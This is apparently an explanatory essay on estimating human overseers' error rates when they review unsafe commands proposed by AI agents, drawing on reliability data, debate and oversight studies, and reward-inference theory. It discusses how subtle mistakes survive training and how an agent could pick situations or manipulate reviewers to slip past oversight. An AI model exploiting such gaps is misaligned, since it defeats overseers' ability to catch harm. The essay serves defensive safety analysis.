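With ρ = 0.3, the probability that both reviewers miss a command is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% it would be if their errors were independent. When the first reviewer misses a command, the second also misses it about a third of the time.

A third reviewer may not help much. Suppose the correlation arises because all reviewers always miss the same few unsafe commands and miss the rest independently. To produce these figures, the commands they all miss must make up about 1.6% of unsafe commands, and adding reviewers cannot reduce the joint miss rate below that.

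Joint misses are easier to measure than a very low individual rate. In 1,000 trials with planted unsafe commands, two independent reviewers would both miss about 2.5 commands, while the correlated pair would both miss about 17. But the company has to know which commands were unsafe, because comparing the reviewers' findings won't reveal a command that both missed.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Every system missed the other seven, which were all omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper.

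A panel of people can make a shared mistake more likely. If each person has a 60% chance of misjudging a question, a majority of 101 people gets it wrong about 98% of the time. Voudouris's *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* proposes juries for AI debates but warns of this effect when jurors have the same biases.

### Error rates from other industries

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make mistakes in settings such as nuclear plants and air traffic control. The basic measure is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) draws on figures from NASA, the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL and the US nuclear regulator. It reports that this rate is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for most safety-critical and enterprise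 uses.

Even at the bottom of that range, as calculated earlier, 1,000 independent unsafe proposals are more likely than not to produce at least one failure. Reviewing an AI system's work can be much harder than the tasks behind these figures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, a miss rate of around 70%.

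More detailed data make it possible to adjust error probabilities for the situation. According to *KRAIL* (2024), the IDHEAS-DATA collection has 27 tables, three of which give base error probabilities by scenario familiarity, information reliability and task complexity. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) counts 20 factors that influence performance and 555 combinations of conditions and actions that have an error probability. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% for every combination would take about 1.7 million error-free trials in total.

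*Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), a study of how inspectors interpret X-ray images in the French nuclear industry, notes that early methods of assessing human reliability neglect context and errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing instead of failing to act. An engineer who replaces one unsafe command with another makes such an error. The study uses a later method that accounts for working conditions, but its results are qualitative, so a proof can't use them directly.

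These data are still useful for rejecting implausible assumptions. If a proof needs a miss rate of one in a million from a person working under time pressure, it should include an explanation of why this person is so much more reliable than a plant operator.

### The same task with a different system

A person's error rate also depends on the system they supervise. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put colored shapes into matching holes. Each person saw 64 attempts and could push the arm toward the right hole. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

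| | Robot succeeds 25% of the time | Robot succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its failures. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt.

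The study also varied how legible the robot's motion was, meaning how early its path revealed where it was going. Legibility had no significant effect on either error rate, though with only ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Legibility did affect timing, in that people corrected the better robot earlier than the worse one when its path was legible or direct, but the study found no such difference when the path was misleading.

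Pooling the two groups gives a miss rate of about 9%, which is three times too high for the better robot and somewhat too low for the worse one. The study can't separate the effect of the robot's competence from the effect of how often it failed, because people supervising the worse robot also got three times as much practice at catching failures. It also doesn't show how people would supervise a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

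Overseers can also copy the system's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests a simple strategy of answering if you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they answer 82% correctly, but the person never catches a model mistake they couldn't have spotted alone.

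In the main experiment, 106 people each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right 75% of the time. Participants researched each answer online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received research questions written by the model. Participants judged correctly 73% of the time with these questions and 74% without, about as often as if they had accepted every answer. After the research, their confidence in the model's answers rose on average, even when the answers were wrong.

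Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants often took the absence of contradicting evidence as support for the model, but experts judged that only 39% of the model's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The study tested two simple forms of help for non-experts, and the result may not apply to stronger methods. Still, it would be a mistake for a proof to treat someone who has already read the AI's answer as an independent check on it.

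### People and models as debate judges

Debate is one of those stronger methods. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

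Human judges chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. They didn't improve when a single model argued for one claim. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Even after these gains, the error rates of 35–42% are far above the 1% in the examples for Irving's debate model. Keeping only the most confident judgements (at least 85 out of 100) raised accuracy to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the answers.

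Among model judges with no instructed beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Larger panels of copies of the same model did no better than smaller ones.

Two other 2026 studies used only models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticize it. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

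In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together instead of competing. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did worse than debate with the two stronger judges. A developer who measures a model judge's error rate therefore can't assume that a person, or even another model, would have the same rate.

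### Mistakes that survive training

Even an accurate measurement of human error can go out of date, because training on human approval mainly removes the mistakes that reviewers catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this effect, which can occur even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive.

Suppose an AI system's work contains 100 mistakes, of which 90 are crude and 10 are subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so they miss 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 mistakes, or 12.5%. Now suppose training eliminates each kind of mistake at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 4.5 crude mistakes and 8 subtle ones. Reviewers miss 6.6 of these 12.5, so their miss rate has risen to 53% even though they are as skilled as before.

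The system has improved, because fewer mistakes get past review. But a proof that used the old miss rate would predict only 1.6 missed mistakes, about a quarter of the true number. Training could also increase the number of missed mistakes if it made 20 of the crude ones subtle instead of eliminating them.

The paper gives other reasons to expect review to become harder. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model under evaluation. They can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

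Developers should therefore measure the miss rate on the trained system's own mistakes and repeat the measurement after further training. Planted errors can't fully replace these mistakes, because the people who plant them may not think of the subtle ones. Finding the system's real mistakes takes a more reliable check than the reviewers, such as the expert team that Irving suggests for debate, but that check may share some of the reviewers' blind spots.

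### What behavior alone cannot reveal

A record of the decisions people already make at work doesn't show which of them were mistakes, so it isn't enough to estimate error rates, though using it would take less work. Suppose the engineer blocks 95% of commands that delete backups. She may want to keep the backups and make a mistake 5% of the time, want to delete them and make a mistake 95% of the time, or make no mistakes because she wanted what she chose in each case.

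*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. The paper proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help identify their reward function, because a strange enough planner could also produce the new behavior.

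Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If a planner and a reward explain what someone does, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, and this second explanation is about as simple. The explanation that everyone always does what they want may be simpler still. The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some assumptions it can't get from observation about what people want or how they go wrong.

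Measuring a corrector's errors requires an assumption about which commands are unsafe. In a planted test, the designers decide this in advance, so misses are easy to count. The requirement is a more serious problem for a system that learns what is safe from the corrector's own decisions, as in assistance games.

Such a system has to assume a model of human error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much error a slightly wrong model can cause in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between the assumed and true behavior by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

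Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a human model can be as close as we like to the truth in every state and still lead to a very wrong estimate of the reward. The squared error can exceed half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data. Narrow spikes of probability at those actions hardly change the overall behavior, but they can change which reward best explains the data.

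Their second theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. The data must identify a single best reward under the true model, and both models must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × D,

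where D is the average KL divergence over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly log-concave the models are. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the bound is 0.04. Halving D halves the bound, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

The bound can still be very loose. For a person who misunderstands how their actions affect the world, Hong and colleagues bound D by 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the size of the misunderstanding, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000.

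Their experiments were more encouraging. In simple grid worlds and a lunar lander game, with several simulated biases, smaller errors in the human model led to smaller errors in the reward. They found the same with data from ten people, though they trained a single policy to imitate all ten and improved the human model only by moving it steadily toward that policy.

Choosing the wrong kind of bias can be more harmful. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may ignore a large reward further away, and a system that assumes noisy rationality will conclude they don't want it. This is consistent with the second theorem, because such a person behaves very differently from the assumed model.

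*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if designers know exactly how a person makes decisions, the person's behavior determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state.

### Choosing among four models

Designers can represent human error in at least four ways. Models that assume less about the person generally lead to weaker conclusions.

| Model of the corrector | What designers must establish | What they can prove | When the proof stops applying |
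|---|---|---|---|
| One error rate | The miss rate on a representative sample | A bound on expected failures | The agent changes the mix of situations |
| A rate for each situation | Every rate, and how the agent's actions change the situation | The failure probability under the worst agent policy | A situation is missing, or a rate is wrong |
| A range of rates for each situation | Limits that contain the true rate | A bound for every rate in the range | A true rate lies outside its range |
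| An adversary with a budget | A cap on how many answers can be wrong | A guarantee wherever those errors fall | The errors exceed the cap |

The third model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability can take any value within a range. A robust Markov decision process generalizes this to other sets of possible distributions. To find the worst case, an algorithm typically works backward from the last step. In each state, it chooses the agent action and the probabilities that together make failure most likely.

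Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 unsafe commands in a test. She misses nine of 900 familiar ones and ten of 100 unfamiliar ones. The agent will later propose ten unsafe commands, and a single miss causes a failure.

- With one error rate of 1.9%, the chance of failure is about 17%.
- With a separate rate for each situation, the worst agent proposes only unfamiliar commands. She misses 10% of those, so the chance of failure is 65%.
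- With ten misses in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the unfamiliar rate runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%. At the upper end, the chance of failure is 86%.
- An adversary who can cause one wrong answer always succeeds. But if the agent had to get two commands approved to do any harm, such as deleting a table and then its backup, a budget of one would never be enough.

A single rate may be adequate if the system can't influence which situations come up and nobody has trained it against the reviewer. Otherwise a single figure such as 17% is misleading, and a range for each situation is safer but requires more data. With a simple correction for multiple tests, being 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1% in every one of 20 situations takes about 6,000 error-free trials in each, or 120,000 in total.

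Ranges can also be too pessimistic. In the robot study, people either missed many failures or made many needless corrections, depending on the robot. A model with a separate range for each error would allow both worst rates at once, 11.3% and 9.8%, although neither group behaved that way. A robust model can exclude this combination by specifying which pairs of rates can occur together, but the algorithm may then take much longer to find the worst case.

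The budget model is the only one of the four that needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when an agent may deliberately manipulate its overseer. But testing can't establish the cap on errors, since an agent may find errors that the test never provoked. Designers have to enforce the cap some other way, for instance by letting the agent run only one irreversible command before a separate team audits the result.
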